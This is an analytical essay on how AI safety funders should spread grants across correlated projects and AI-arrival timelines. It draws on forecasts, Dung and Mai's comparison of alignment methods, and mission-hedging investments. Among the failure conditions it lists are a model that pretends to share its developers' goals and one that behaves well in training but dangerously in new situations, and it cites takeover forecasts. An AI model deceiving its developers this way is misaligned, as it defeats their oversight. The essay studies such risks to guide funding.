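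The replies are mostly about poverty, and they are less reassuring for AI safety funders, many of whom hold their wealth in AI companies. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* lists sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares among the expected sources of new money. Trammell adds that future donations are uncertain anyway, because causes go in and out of fashion.

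### What AI safety grants have in common

Grants to unrelated organisations can rise and fall in value together, just as investments can. The value of many AI safety grants depends on when AI arrives. Suppose 20 research projects are useful only if AI comes early, which has a 70% chance. If it does, each project has an independent 50% chance of success, so its overall chance is 35%. If the projects were fully independent, with the same 35% chance each, the probability that all 20 failed would be about 1 in 5,500. Here it is about 30%, because all of them are useless if AI comes late. Funding another 80 such projects would hardly change that.

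Many grants also depend on the same few companies. A new safety method protects people only if the developers of the most capable systems use it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often some performance. They think private developers are unlikely to accept a high safety tax, for fear of falling behind. Two technically unrelated methods could therefore both go unused for the same commercial reason.

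Policy grants often depend on the same political conditions. One grant may pay for drafting a law and another for a public campaign, but an unsympathetic new government could defeat both. A frightening accident could make both succeed.

Shared technical assumptions are harder to see from outside. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They found the most overlap among three methods that fit easily into the way companies already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system that follows written principles, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail in five of the seven conditions:

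- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

A funder who backed a separate team for each of these three methods would have little protection against any of the five conditions. Other pairs of methods share far fewer failure conditions. One such pair is AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai list only one condition that clearly threatens both, which is dangerous behaviour in new situations, though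 nobody knows whether the two methods would work together in practice.

Their classification rests on theoretical argument, and they call it exploratory. It records only whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, not how likely the condition is. A funder can't calculate a correlation from it, but can look for shared weaknesses in the same way, by listing what would make each grant fail and checking which causes recur.

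### Grants that pay off in the worse future

Common risk can change which grant is best, even for a very small funder. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the good one most other safety work succeeds, and in the bad one most of it fails. Project A adds 10 units of benefit, but only in the good future, and Project B adds 8, but only in the bad one. A risk-neutral funder picks A, which adds 5 units on average, compared with 4 for B.

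B wins whenever a unit is worth more than 1.25 times as much in the bad future. If it is worth 1.5 times as much, B wins by 6 to 5. B still wins, by 0.006 to 0.005, if both projects shrink to a thousandth of their size. This is the covariance term from the earlier discussion of small gifts.

Whether 1.5 is reasonable depends on the curvature, η, and on how much smaller the total is in the bad future. If value is logarithmic (η = 1), a unit is worth 1.5 times as much when the total is two-thirds of its level in the good future. The total would have to fall to 44% of that level if η is 0.5, but only to 82% if η is 2.

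The funder must also avoid counting the same advantage twice. If A's 10 and B's 8 already measure how much each project raises the chance of survival, a funder who cares only about survival should weight them equally and choose A. The extra weight makes sense if the units measure an intermediate output, such as working safety tools, and a tool reduces the risk more when most of the others have failed.

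### When one success is enough

Correlation can matter even to a risk-neutral funder, because it can change the average result. Suppose two safeguards each have a 30% chance of working.

| How the safeguards are related | At least one works | Both work | Average number that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% | 0.6 |
| They are independent | 51% | 9% | 0.6 |
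| They never succeed together | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |

If one success is enough to prevent the catastrophe, the funder wants the correlation as low as possible. If both safeguards have to work, the funder wants a high correlation. If each success does a separate amount of good, the average total is the same in every row, so the correlation doesn't matter to a risk-neutral funder.

For any correlation ρ between the two safeguards,

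chance that at least one works = 0.51 - 0.21ρ

chance that both work = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

If two safeguards each fail 70% of the time, they must fail together at least 40% of the time, so their correlation ρ can't be lower than about -0.43.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that research often belongs in the first of these cases. An investor whose two shares both rise keeps both gains, but society gains little when a second team makes the same discovery. They add that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Rival approaches may then be negatively correlated, as in the bottom row of the table.

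A funder should therefore accept somewhat worse odds from a project that fails in different circumstances from those already funded. Suppose one safeguard with a 30% chance of working is already in place. Adding a second with the same chance, and a correlation of 0.5 with the first, raises the chance that at least one works by 10.5 percentage points. An independent safeguard needs only a 15% chance of working to add as much.

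Competition can push researchers the other way. Dasgupta and Maskin show that when the winner takes most of the reward, rival teams choose projects that are too similar. If a team tries something different and fails, a rival is more likely to succeed than if their projects had been similar, but the team gets no reward for that. Suppose a second team can choose between the similar 30% project and an independent one with a 20% chance of success, and that two successful teams would share the credit equally. The similar project earns the team 20% of the credit on average, and the independent one earns it 17%. But the independent one raises the chance that someone solves the problem by 14 percentage points instead of 10.5. A foundation that wants to have funded the winning idea has the same incentive to choose the similar project. This needn't happen in every market. A later paper, *The road not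 taken*, derives conditions under which competing firms duplicate each other's research too much, too little or the right amount.

Correlation matters more as the number of safeguards grows. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the last nine add nothing. Much weaker correlation can still make the estimate based on independence far too low. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, the risk of total failure is at least 1%, however reliable the safeguards are otherwise.

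Some safeguards, however, are parts of a single defence. A test that detects a dangerous model achieves little unless somebody has the legal power to stop the model's release. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and a foundation can afford to prepare one test and one law, each of which will work in only one of those cases. If it prepares both for an early arrival, the defence has a 50% chance of working. If it prepares the test for an early arrival and the law for a late one, the defence fails in either case. Diversifying across timelines makes sense here only if the foundation can afford a complete defence for each.

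### The case for uncorrelated bets

In April 2026, Austin Chen of Manifund announced the *Manifund Essay Prize*, asking what systems could manage a "coming torrent of funding". An essay written in response that year makes the case for uncorrelated bets mentioned near the start of this reference. It assumes that advanced AI will arrive soon and argues that funders should therefore spread their money over approaches that don't fail together. As well as a wider range of projects, it argues for supporting people who differ in their worldviews and in what they count as knowledge. It also warns that funders overlook work whose value they can't specify in advance.

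The two-safeguard example supports part of this. If one success would be enough, low correlation raises the chance that at least one safeguard works, so, as the essay suggests, a funder doesn't have to choose between expected value and robustness. But low correlation helps here because a second success would add little. Portfolio theory's usual benefit, lower variance at the same expected return, doesn't help a funder who cares only about survival.

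A project also needs a reasonable chance of working, because independence from other projects can't make up for a very low chance. If one safeguard with a 30% chance of working is already in place, an independent project with a 1% chance adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance that at least one works. A second 30% safeguard adds 10.5 points, even with a correlation of 0.5 with the first.

Projects based on different worldviews can still fail together. One of the essay's proposals is to strengthen democracy through citizens' assemblies and campaign-finance reform, so that governments can regulate AI well. Such reforms usually take years, so they could fail along with every other slow project if AI arrives as soon as the essay assumes. In another of its examples, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model's behaviour. The resulting model was as capable as one trained on principles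 written by the developer's experts, and showed less bias. Public input may be a better way to choose the principles, but training a model on them through AI feedback still has the weaknesses Dung and Mai found in that technique.

An older post, *Uncorrelated Bets*, bases a different argument on compounding. Its example is an investment that each year has a 95% chance of multiplying the investor's money by ten and a 5% chance of losing it all. Someone who keeps reinvesting everything has about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century. A reply points out that most charitable results don't compound in this way. A successful safety grant usually doesn't give the funder more money for the next one, and a failed grant doesn't wipe out earlier successes. The post's author answered that people and reputation do compound. That is a reason for caution about grants that could discredit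 the whole field, but it doesn't show that funders should diversify grants whose failure would harm nobody else.

Two other replies to *Uncorrelated Bets* are more convincing. The first is that a promising charity may close if nobody funds it now, so a small grant can keep it alive until funders know more. The second is from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Some of its climate grants speed up the move away from fossil fuels, while others develop ways to remove carbon from the air, which will matter more if that move is too slow. Founders Pledge looks for negative correlations like this because each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before. The same reasoning favors project B over project A.

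Funders can also make their own mistakes less correlated. *Regranting in 2026* argues for giving budgets to many part-time grantmakers, because any one grantmaker's contacts and expertise are limited. If each of ten grantmakers has an independent 30% chance of spotting a good but unusual project, there is a 97% chance that at least one will fund it. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fund that project. Ten grantmakers who read the same forecasts and trust the same advisers would find fewer of the good projects and fund fewer of the harmful ones.

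## Whether work for long timelines is a hedge

Founders Pledge's carbon-removal grants are a hedge in the financial sense, since they matter most if its other climate grants fail. People who fund AI work often also use "hedge" for slow projects, such as founding a research field, that will help only if AI arrives late. But they may be describing any of four decisions. The only one that requires the funder to dislike risk is insurance, which means accepting a lower expected result in return for protection. The funder may instead spread its money because the best projects of each kind run out, give extra weight to a timeline in which its work would do more, or bet on the timeline it thinks likelier.

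### Two projects and four decisions

Suppose a funder has to choose between two projects, and counts AI as early if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031. Project E, research on the safety of today's models, does 10 units of good per million dollars in the early-AI world and 2 in the late-AI world. Project L, a new research institute, would open too late to do anything in the early-AI world, but does 15 units per million in the late one. If the chance of early AI is q, the expected values are

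E: 10q + 2(1 - q)

L: 15(1 - q)

They are equal when q is 13/23, or about 57%. Below that, L is better.

| Chance of early AI | Expected value of E | Expected value of L | What choosing L amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.2 | 9.0 | A bet on the likelier timeline |
| 55% | 6.4 | 6.75 | Extra weight on the timeline where money does more |
| 70% | 7.6 | 4.5 | Insurance, at an expected cost of 3.1 |

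When the funder puts the chance of early AI at 40%, it expects AI to come late, so choosing L, the work suited to a late arrival, involves no caution. At 55%, it expects AI to come early but still chooses L, because L does so much good if AI comes late. A risk-neutral funder would make both choices.

Diminishing returns can also be a reason to fund L, even at 70%. The figures for E are for the next million dollars, and the value of another million falls as the funder uses up E's best opportunities. Once it has fallen by 41%, from 7.6 to 4.5, the next million should go to L. If returns are logarithmic, this happens when total spending on E has grown by about 70%. Splitting the budget at that point does not reduce expected value.

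### What the 3.1 units buy

A funder who chooses L at 70%, before E's returns have fallen, gives up 3.1 units per million dollars and has to justify the loss. The choice also makes the result less steady. L's payoff has a standard deviation of 6.9, compared with 3.7 for E, because L will probably achieve nothing.

L can make the result less variable only in combination with E. Suppose one funder pays for all the work of both kinds. If it puts 65% of its money into E and 35% into L, it gets about 6.5 units per million regardless of when AI arrives. With E alone, it would get 10 or 2, depending on the arrival date. How much it should put into L to reduce this variation depends on its aversion to risk, denoted here by η.

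| η | Share for L | Good done if AI is early | Good done if AI is late | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or less | 0% | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9.3 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 19% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 27% | 7.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| No limit | 35% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Even an extremely cautious funder would put only about a third of its money into L.

The table counts only the good that E and L do, but a funder should care about the overall outcome, which also depends on everyone else's work. At 70%, a small funder should prefer L only if a unit of good is worth at least 1.8 times as much in the late-AI world. That could be true if nearly everyone else had paid for early-AI work that would be useless by then. But if early AI is the more dangerous case, a unit is worth more in the early-AI world. E is then the insurance, and a risk-averse funder should hold less of L than a risk-neutral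 one.

AI might also arrive late because other grants succeeded. If a campaign wins an international agreement to slow AI development, the institute gets the years it needs. L then does well when the rest of the portfolio has done well, which is the opposite of a hedge. That link can still be a good reason to fund L, because extra years are more valuable if someone has prepared to use them.

Risk aversion gives no reason to choose L if the funder cares only about survival and the units measure changes in the probability of survival. By the two-outcome argument, that funder should choose E at 70%.

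### Preparing for early AI, or betting on it

Ord uses "hedging" in *Broad Timelines* mainly for protection against early AI, so the insurance he means looks more like E than L. He suggests leaning towards short timelines somewhat more than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI came early. An extra dollar of preparation probably does more when few people have prepared, which gives even a risk-neutral funder a reason to lean this way. Poor preparation also makes the early-AI world worse, which gives a risk-averse funder a further reason to do good there.

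Ord directs this advice at governments, academics and civil society. He thinks specialists in AI risk already lean heavily towards early AI, and may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on it, because he sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. Those calls are weak evidence about where the money goes, and he says the full portfolio is hard to see. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that someone should analyse how the field's effort divides between timelines.

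Whether specialists are betting depends on what they believe, so even full accounts of the field's spending wouldn't show it. With the payoffs above, a specialist who puts everything into E is maximising expected value if they think early AI has a 70% chance, but gives up 8.4 units per million dollars if they think the chance is 20%.

Planning only for the most likely period can also leave out most of the possibilities. *Broad Timelines* divides a forecast by Kokotajlo, made before his most recent revisions, into American presidential terms. It gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A funder who planned only for the next term would have a 65% chance of being wrong about when it arrives.

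Ord argues for slow projects on the basis of their expected value, not as insurance. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore has about 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline, so a five-year project is better than a quick one if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when AI doesn't arrive first. The 80% is slightly too high, because a book that begins to have an effect in year five has little time to help if AI arrives in year six.

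Ord also adjusts in the other direction, because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes quick work more valuable. This sometimes raises the value of quick work by more than the risk of being late lowers the value of slow work. If neglect multiplies the value of quick work by 1.5, for example, the book has to be about 1.9 times as good. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be their best about half the time after both adjustments. He notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

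L's 15 units are harder to estimate than E's 10, because a late-AI world could be very different from today's. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models. By 2035, today's leading companies may have collapsed, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what the public wants from AI regulation. If plans made now fit that world so badly that L does only 10 units of good there, L is the better choice only when the chance of early AI is below 44%.

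If AI arrives late, some early-AI work could also prove harmful, and Ord shares Cotton-Barratt's worry about false alarms. Suppose E includes a public campaign that damages the field's reputation enough to lower E's payoff in the late-AI world from 2 to -3. L is then better unless the chance of early AI exceeds 64%.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Recent forecasts of the chance of early AI fall both above and below 57%. The shortest timelines come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. All of them think that by the end of 2027 there will probably be an AI system so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will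 outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their own forecasts had each given at most a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion, so a funder has grounds both to expect AI sooner and to distrust the model.

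Others have also shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are reacting too strongly. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show that an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, which might require data that is slow to collect. He also doubts how much AI is helping. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that it made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI put a similar choice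 to its researchers, they typically said they would give up 40% of their team, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times. These are good reasons to doubt a forecast for 2027, but they are much less relevant to 2031, the cut-off for E and L.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much later date. Its median is 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The typical expert thinks such agreement is 80% likely and, if it occurs, gives a 25% chance that it will occur by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and less by 2031.

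| Forecast | Chance of early AI | Expected value of E | Expected value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Below 20% | Below 3.6 | Above 12 |
| Ord | About 20% | 3.6 | 12 |
| Greenblatt | About 50% | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Lifland and colleagues, top of their range | At least 65% | At least 7.2 | At most 5.25 |

The comparison is rough because the forecasts define AI's arrival differently. The lowest estimate in Lifland and colleagues' range is a 35% chance that AI arrives before 2028. At that estimate, E is still the better choice if, should AI not arrive before 2028, there is at least a one in three chance that it arrives in the following four years.

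The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report, and recent forecasting errors suggest that its dates are too late. Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Leaders of AI companies erred slightly in the other direction, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took 6 to 18 months. Progress has also been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and others. So a funder has reason to expect AI well before the panel's dates, but perhaps a little later than the shortest forecasts.

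Lifland and colleagues' forecast that automated AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Suppose the chance of early AI is 80% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown lasting beyond 2031 is 30%. The overall chance of early AI is then 56%, which makes L very slightly better. A funder who uses such a forecast as its value for q would be ignoring the possibility of a slowdown, which some of its grants may be meant to bring about.

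The expected values of E and L depend only on the funder's overall probability, so it can average the forecasts, giving more weight to those it trusts more, without deciding which one is right. Suppose it would estimate 70% from its own evidence but thinks a forecast of 20% might be right. Once it gives the lower forecast more than about a 27% chance of being right, its overall probability falls below 57% and L becomes the better choice. Because L then has the higher expected value, the funder gives up no expected value by choosing it, though it might well call the choice a hedge against being wrong.

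Forecasts can cross the 57% threshold in less time than it takes to open an institute. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened some of their medians by more than a year in one quarter. A funder that switched between E and L with every update would probably finish neither, so it should require strong evidence before abandoning a project it has started.

### Which timeline gives money more to do

These results depend on the invented payoffs of E and L, and funders disagree about what realistic payoffs would be. In his reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt argues that most people should focus on short timelines because work has more impact if AI arrives soon. In that case, fewer people will have worked on the problem beforehand, the danger is greater, and planning is easier because the world will have changed little. He also thinks that planning for the near future makes people more realistic.

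Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. E and L already have some of this asymmetry. If E did 8 units of good in the late-AI world instead of 2, L would be better only when the chance of early AI was below 41%. Forethought agrees that research for short timelines builds a community that can later turn to other problems, but points out that postponing some long-timeline work has a real downside.

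In Forethought's note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise be good, so comparing opportunities to reduce risk isn't enough. They measure how good the future would be by the chance that, without a takeover, it is close to the best possible. This requires four steps: humanity avoids extreme concentration of power, it avoids other catastrophes, people with good enough values have influence, and those people reason and bargain well. MacAskill and Taylor each guessed a probability for every step and multiplied the four together.

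| AI research fully automated by | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of three to five, but both are highest for 2035. The earlier estimates of how much more the future is worth with a 2035 arrival come from these figures. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, so on her figures the 2035 future is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 90%.) The 2027 future is worth less mainly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 future is worth less mainly because China is more likely to be leading.

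Suppose the payoffs of E and L measure reductions in takeover risk, and that early AI arrives in 2027 and late AI in 2035. Weighting each world by the value of its future raises the break-even chance of early AI from 57% to between 63% and 66%. This strengthens the case for L, though E is still better if the chance of early AI is 70%. If late AI arrives in 2045 instead, the same weighting lowers the break-even chance to between 47% and 56%, which weakens the case for L.

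MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to researchers and funders. A researcher or policymaker who knows the field and can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. To justify this, their work would need to reduce takeover risk 1.3 to 1.5 times as much on short timelines as on 2035 timelines, which the pair find plausible. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because short timelines leave little time to train people or build organisations, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. With more time, a foundation might also be able to pay for many safely controlled AI researchers as capable as human ones. For work that makes the future better if AI doesn't take over, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on timelines as long as 2045.

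The advice to funders need not conflict with the earlier argument that money is scarce until new donations arrive in 2028, because a field can have good uses for another $100 million this year but none for another $10 billion. A small foundation should therefore be more hesitant than a very large one to follow this advice.

The authors don't put much trust in their numbers. They initially expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, and say that if they had made the estimates on another day, short timelines might have come out best. They consider the method more important than the result. In his reply, Greenblatt shares some of this uncertainty. The objection he takes most seriously is that much of the work should aim at making the future better, and that such work might do more on longer timelines, though he doesn't currently believe either claim.

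Delaney shows that how dangerous people think AI is can also change which timelines they should work on. If they think catastrophe is unlikely, most of the remaining danger may lie in unusually early arrivals, and they should work on those. People who think catastrophe is very likely may see a realistic chance of survival only if AI comes late, and should work on that case instead. Both conclusions follow from the logistic success curve, a model Delaney mentions, in which a given amount of work multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor whatever those odds are. A little extra work therefore raises the probability of survival, p, in proportion to p(1 - p), which is largest when p is 1/2.

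Suppose an optimist puts the chance of survival at 70% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. Extra work then does about 4.4 times as much good if AI comes early as if it comes late. A pessimist who puts those chances at 5% and 40% should conclude that extra work does about five times as much good if AI comes late. Both think early AI is more dangerous, but the optimist should fund work for short timelines and the pessimist should fund work for long ones.

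Delaney also argues that switching from short-timeline to long-timeline work is easier than switching back, because if AI turns out to be slow there will be time to make new plans. Suppose a funder can pay for one project now and, if AI hasn't arrived, another in five years. Opening the institute in five years would do 12 units of good instead of 15, and the best alternative use of the later money would do 4. If the funder starts with E, it gets 10 units if AI comes early and 14 if it comes late. If it starts with L, it gets 0 if AI comes early and 19 if it comes late. Starting with E is now better whenever the chance of early AI is above 33%, compared with 57% before.

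The argument fails for work that can't be hurried later. Delaney gives community building as an example, because it needs many years of steady effort. If opening the institute five years late would make it almost worthless, the break-even chance returns to 57%.

Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines slightly stronger and suggests aiming at "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. Work that is ready by then has a 70% chance of being in time. Ord's book passes this test on his own forecast, since AI has only a 20% chance of arriving before the book has an effect. But the date varies widely between forecasts. It is 2027 or soon after for Lifland and colleagues, and the mid-2040s for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

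Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. They should also specialise, even if they agree about the probabilities, so that someone who already works at a leading AI company prepares for very early AI and a school pupil prepares for a later arrival. None of this is insurance, because the reason to aim earlier than the median is that work may do more good if AI arrives early.

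### Pandemic and nuclear work

Nuclear work can have payoffs much like L's. If AI will end the danger of nuclear war, a lasting programme does most of its good when AI comes late, as the comparison of five and fifty years showed. But Forethought's estimates suggest that the difference between early and late AI is smaller for war and engineered pandemics taken together. These estimates cover the next century or so and assume that humanity avoids both AI takeover and extreme concentration of power.

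| AI research fully automated by | Risk of other catastrophes, Taylor | Risk of other catastrophes, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2035 | 4% | 3% |
| 2045 | 5% | 4.5% |

Between the first row and the last, the wait for AI grows from about one year to about nineteen, but the risk grows only 1.7-fold on Taylor's figures, which she describes as guesses, and threefold on MacAskill's. On these estimates, much of the danger must come with advanced AI or after it, instead of building up during the wait. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2045, and a programme removes a tenth of the risk in either case. The late-AI world then accounts for 42% of the programme's expected benefit on Taylor's figures and 56% on MacAskill's, compared with about 80% in the earlier example. This assumes that the programme is ready by 2027, which might be true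 of a vaccine stockpile but almost certainly not of a new treaty.

Each of the four decisions could lead a funder to this work. A funder who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects decades of exposure to the risk of nuclear war and is betting on the likelier timeline. One who expects early AI may still fund a nuclear programme because it would do so much more if AI arrived late. Another may think that AI safety funding has grown so much that the best grants there are already funded, and the next dollar does more for pandemic prevention. This last reason would apply even if everyone knew exactly when AI would arrive.

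Work for long timelines is a hedge against late AI if three things are true: the funder expects it to do less good than the best available AI grant, it would do most of its good if AI arrives late, and extra good would be worth more in that case because the world would otherwise go worse. Suppose AI progress stalls in 2029. By then the field has spent most of its money on methods for models that no longer matter, the public has stopped listening to it, and the world faces several more decades with nuclear weapons. A funder who thinks this future would go unusually badly, and who cares about wars that leave survivors as well as extinction, could reasonably accept a lower expected return for some protection against it.

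A hedge against mistaken forecasts has to meet the same conditions. The funder's probability of early AI should already account for possible error, as in the 27% example. If nuclear work is the best grant available at that probability, the funder isn't paying for insurance by choosing it. If another grant is better, the possibility of error doesn't justify funding nuclear work instead, because that would count the same doubt twice.

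Work for long timelines is not a hedge against AI safety grants failing. The chances of surviving each risk multiply together, so a nuclear treaty does lasting good only if humanity also survives AI.

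## Investments that pay off when AI arrives early

A foundation that spends only part of its money each year has to invest the rest. Portfolio theory applies literally to these investments, because shares and bonds have market prices and measurable returns. It also offers another way to prepare for AI arriving early, which is to own investments that would gain value if it did. This is a form of mission hedging, or holding investments that gain value in the futures where a philanthropist's money is most needed.

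### Profiting from the problem

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2019) argues in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that some foundations should buy more shares in the companies they oppose. If smoking increases, for example, tobacco shares may rise, and a foundation that owns them has more money to fight lung cancer when there is more of it to prevent. According to the American Economic Association (2019), Roth Tran got the idea from a controversy over the Gates Foundation. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the foundation was investing in companies such as Exxon and Shell that harmed the people it was trying to help, and critics called on it to sell.

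Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to AI and several other causes, and illustrated it with climate change. In the example, mild and severe warming are equally likely. A foundation with $1 million can earn $50,000 from a diversified fund in either case, or buy fossil-fuel shares that earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. If $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming, the diversified fund pays for 2,750 years on average and the fossil-fuel shares for 3,050.

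The fossil-fuel shares earn 30% less on average but let a foundation do 11% more good, so even a risk-neutral foundation should choose them. Unlike insurance, this hedge doesn't lower the expected amount of good. But the result depends on Hillebrandt's assumption that a dollar does ten times as much good in the bad case. If it does less than four times as much, the diversified fund is better.

Roth Tran's working paper (2017), an earlier version with the same title, sets out the general rule. Let m be the marginal value of the foundation's money. Moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes expected utility by

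E[m] × E[r_j - r_k] + (β_j - β_k) × Cov(m, r_m - r_f) + Cov(m, ε_j - ε_k)

The first term is the difference in average returns. In the second, β measures how strongly an asset moves with the market, and r_m - r_f is the market's return minus the return on a safe asset. In the third, ε is the company's project-specific risk. A foundation benefits from this risk if the company does well when the foundation needs money.

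For these investments to make sense, a dollar has to do more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Damage may accelerate as the problem grows, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or a programme's effect may grow in proportion to the problem, as with a campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit.

She also considers reasons to avoid such companies: donors may object, the foundation's staff may hate owning them, and buying shares may help them grow. The evidence she reviews suggests that investors must act on a huge scale to change what large listed companies do. In one model, a polluting company cleaned up only when at least 20% of its investors objected to pollution. This evidence is less reassuring for a donor who buys new shares directly from an AI start-up, because the start-up gets the money.

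### How much risk to take

Before choosing a hedge, a philanthropist has to decide how much investment risk to take at all. The economist Robert Merton worked out a rule in 1969 for someone investing over many years:

fraction of wealth in shares = (μ - r) / (ησ²)

Here μ is the average return on shares, r is the return on a safe asset, and σ is the standard deviation of shares' yearly return (their volatility). Trammell uses 6%, 1% and 14%, which gives the earlier result that 60% in shares is ideal when η is about 4.25.

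Lowering η to 1, the usual assumption for research funding, raises the rule's allocation to shares to 255%. A foundation with $100 million would borrow another $155 million and hold $255 million in shares. Merton's model assumes that prices move smoothly, so the foundation could sell as they fell. In a real market, a sudden 40% drop would lose the foundation $102 million, more than it had before borrowing.

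The amount people save suggests that their η is only a little above 1, so either most of them invest far too cautiously or the rule leaves something out. Trammell thinks it leaves out several things that also matter to philanthropists. Crashes are more common than equally large jumps. Cutting a grant forces the organisation to move to a smaller office and its staff to find other work. And a cause's future donations already behave like a risky investment, which is a reason to keep its current money in safer ones.

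Mission hedging adds one term to Merton's rule. Suppose the value of a dollar rises in proportion to some measure of AI progress, which has volatility σ_b and a correlation of ρ with the investment. The best fraction becomes

(μ - r + ρσσ_b) / (ησ²)

so the investment counts as if it earned an extra ρσσ_b a year. For AI shares with a volatility of 30%, AI progress with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, this bonus is 1.8 percentage points.

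### What volatility costs

A hedge concentrated in one industry is more volatile than a broad fund, and volatility slows compound growth. An investment that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, but the investor has lost a quarter of the money. In the standard model of share prices, the compound growth rate is roughly the average return minus σ²/2, where σ is the volatility.

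Suppose a broad fund has a volatility of 15% and compound growth of 5% a year, so its average return is about 6.1%. An AI fund with the same average return but a volatility of 30% has compound growth of only about 1.6%. After 20 years, the typical outcome is 2.7 times the original money in the broad fund and 1.4 times in the AI fund. The average outcome is 3.4 times for both, because the AI fund has a small chance of very large gains.

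The extra volatility costs a funder nothing at η = 0, 3.4 points a year at η = 1, and 6.8 points a year at η = 2.

The bonus of 1.8 points therefore doesn't justify moving a whole endowment into AI shares at η = 1. But small holdings add little volatility. If the two funds have a correlation of 0.7 and the broad fund doesn't move with AI progress, putting 10% into AI shares costs about 0.1 points a year and earns a bonus of nearly 0.2 points. The best allocation under these assumptions is about 18%.

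### Dickens's test for AI

Those figures for AI progress are the hard part. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, tried to estimate them with three proxies:

- **Industry revenue.** Across US industries from 1973 to 2013, yearly revenue growth had an average volatility of about 18%, or 20% measured relative to the whole market. The data are plentiful but only loosely related to AI.
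- **Test scores.** Dickens used a database of AI performance from 1985 to 2019, on tasks such as chess, Atari games and recognising images. The volatility of yearly improvement was about 15%.
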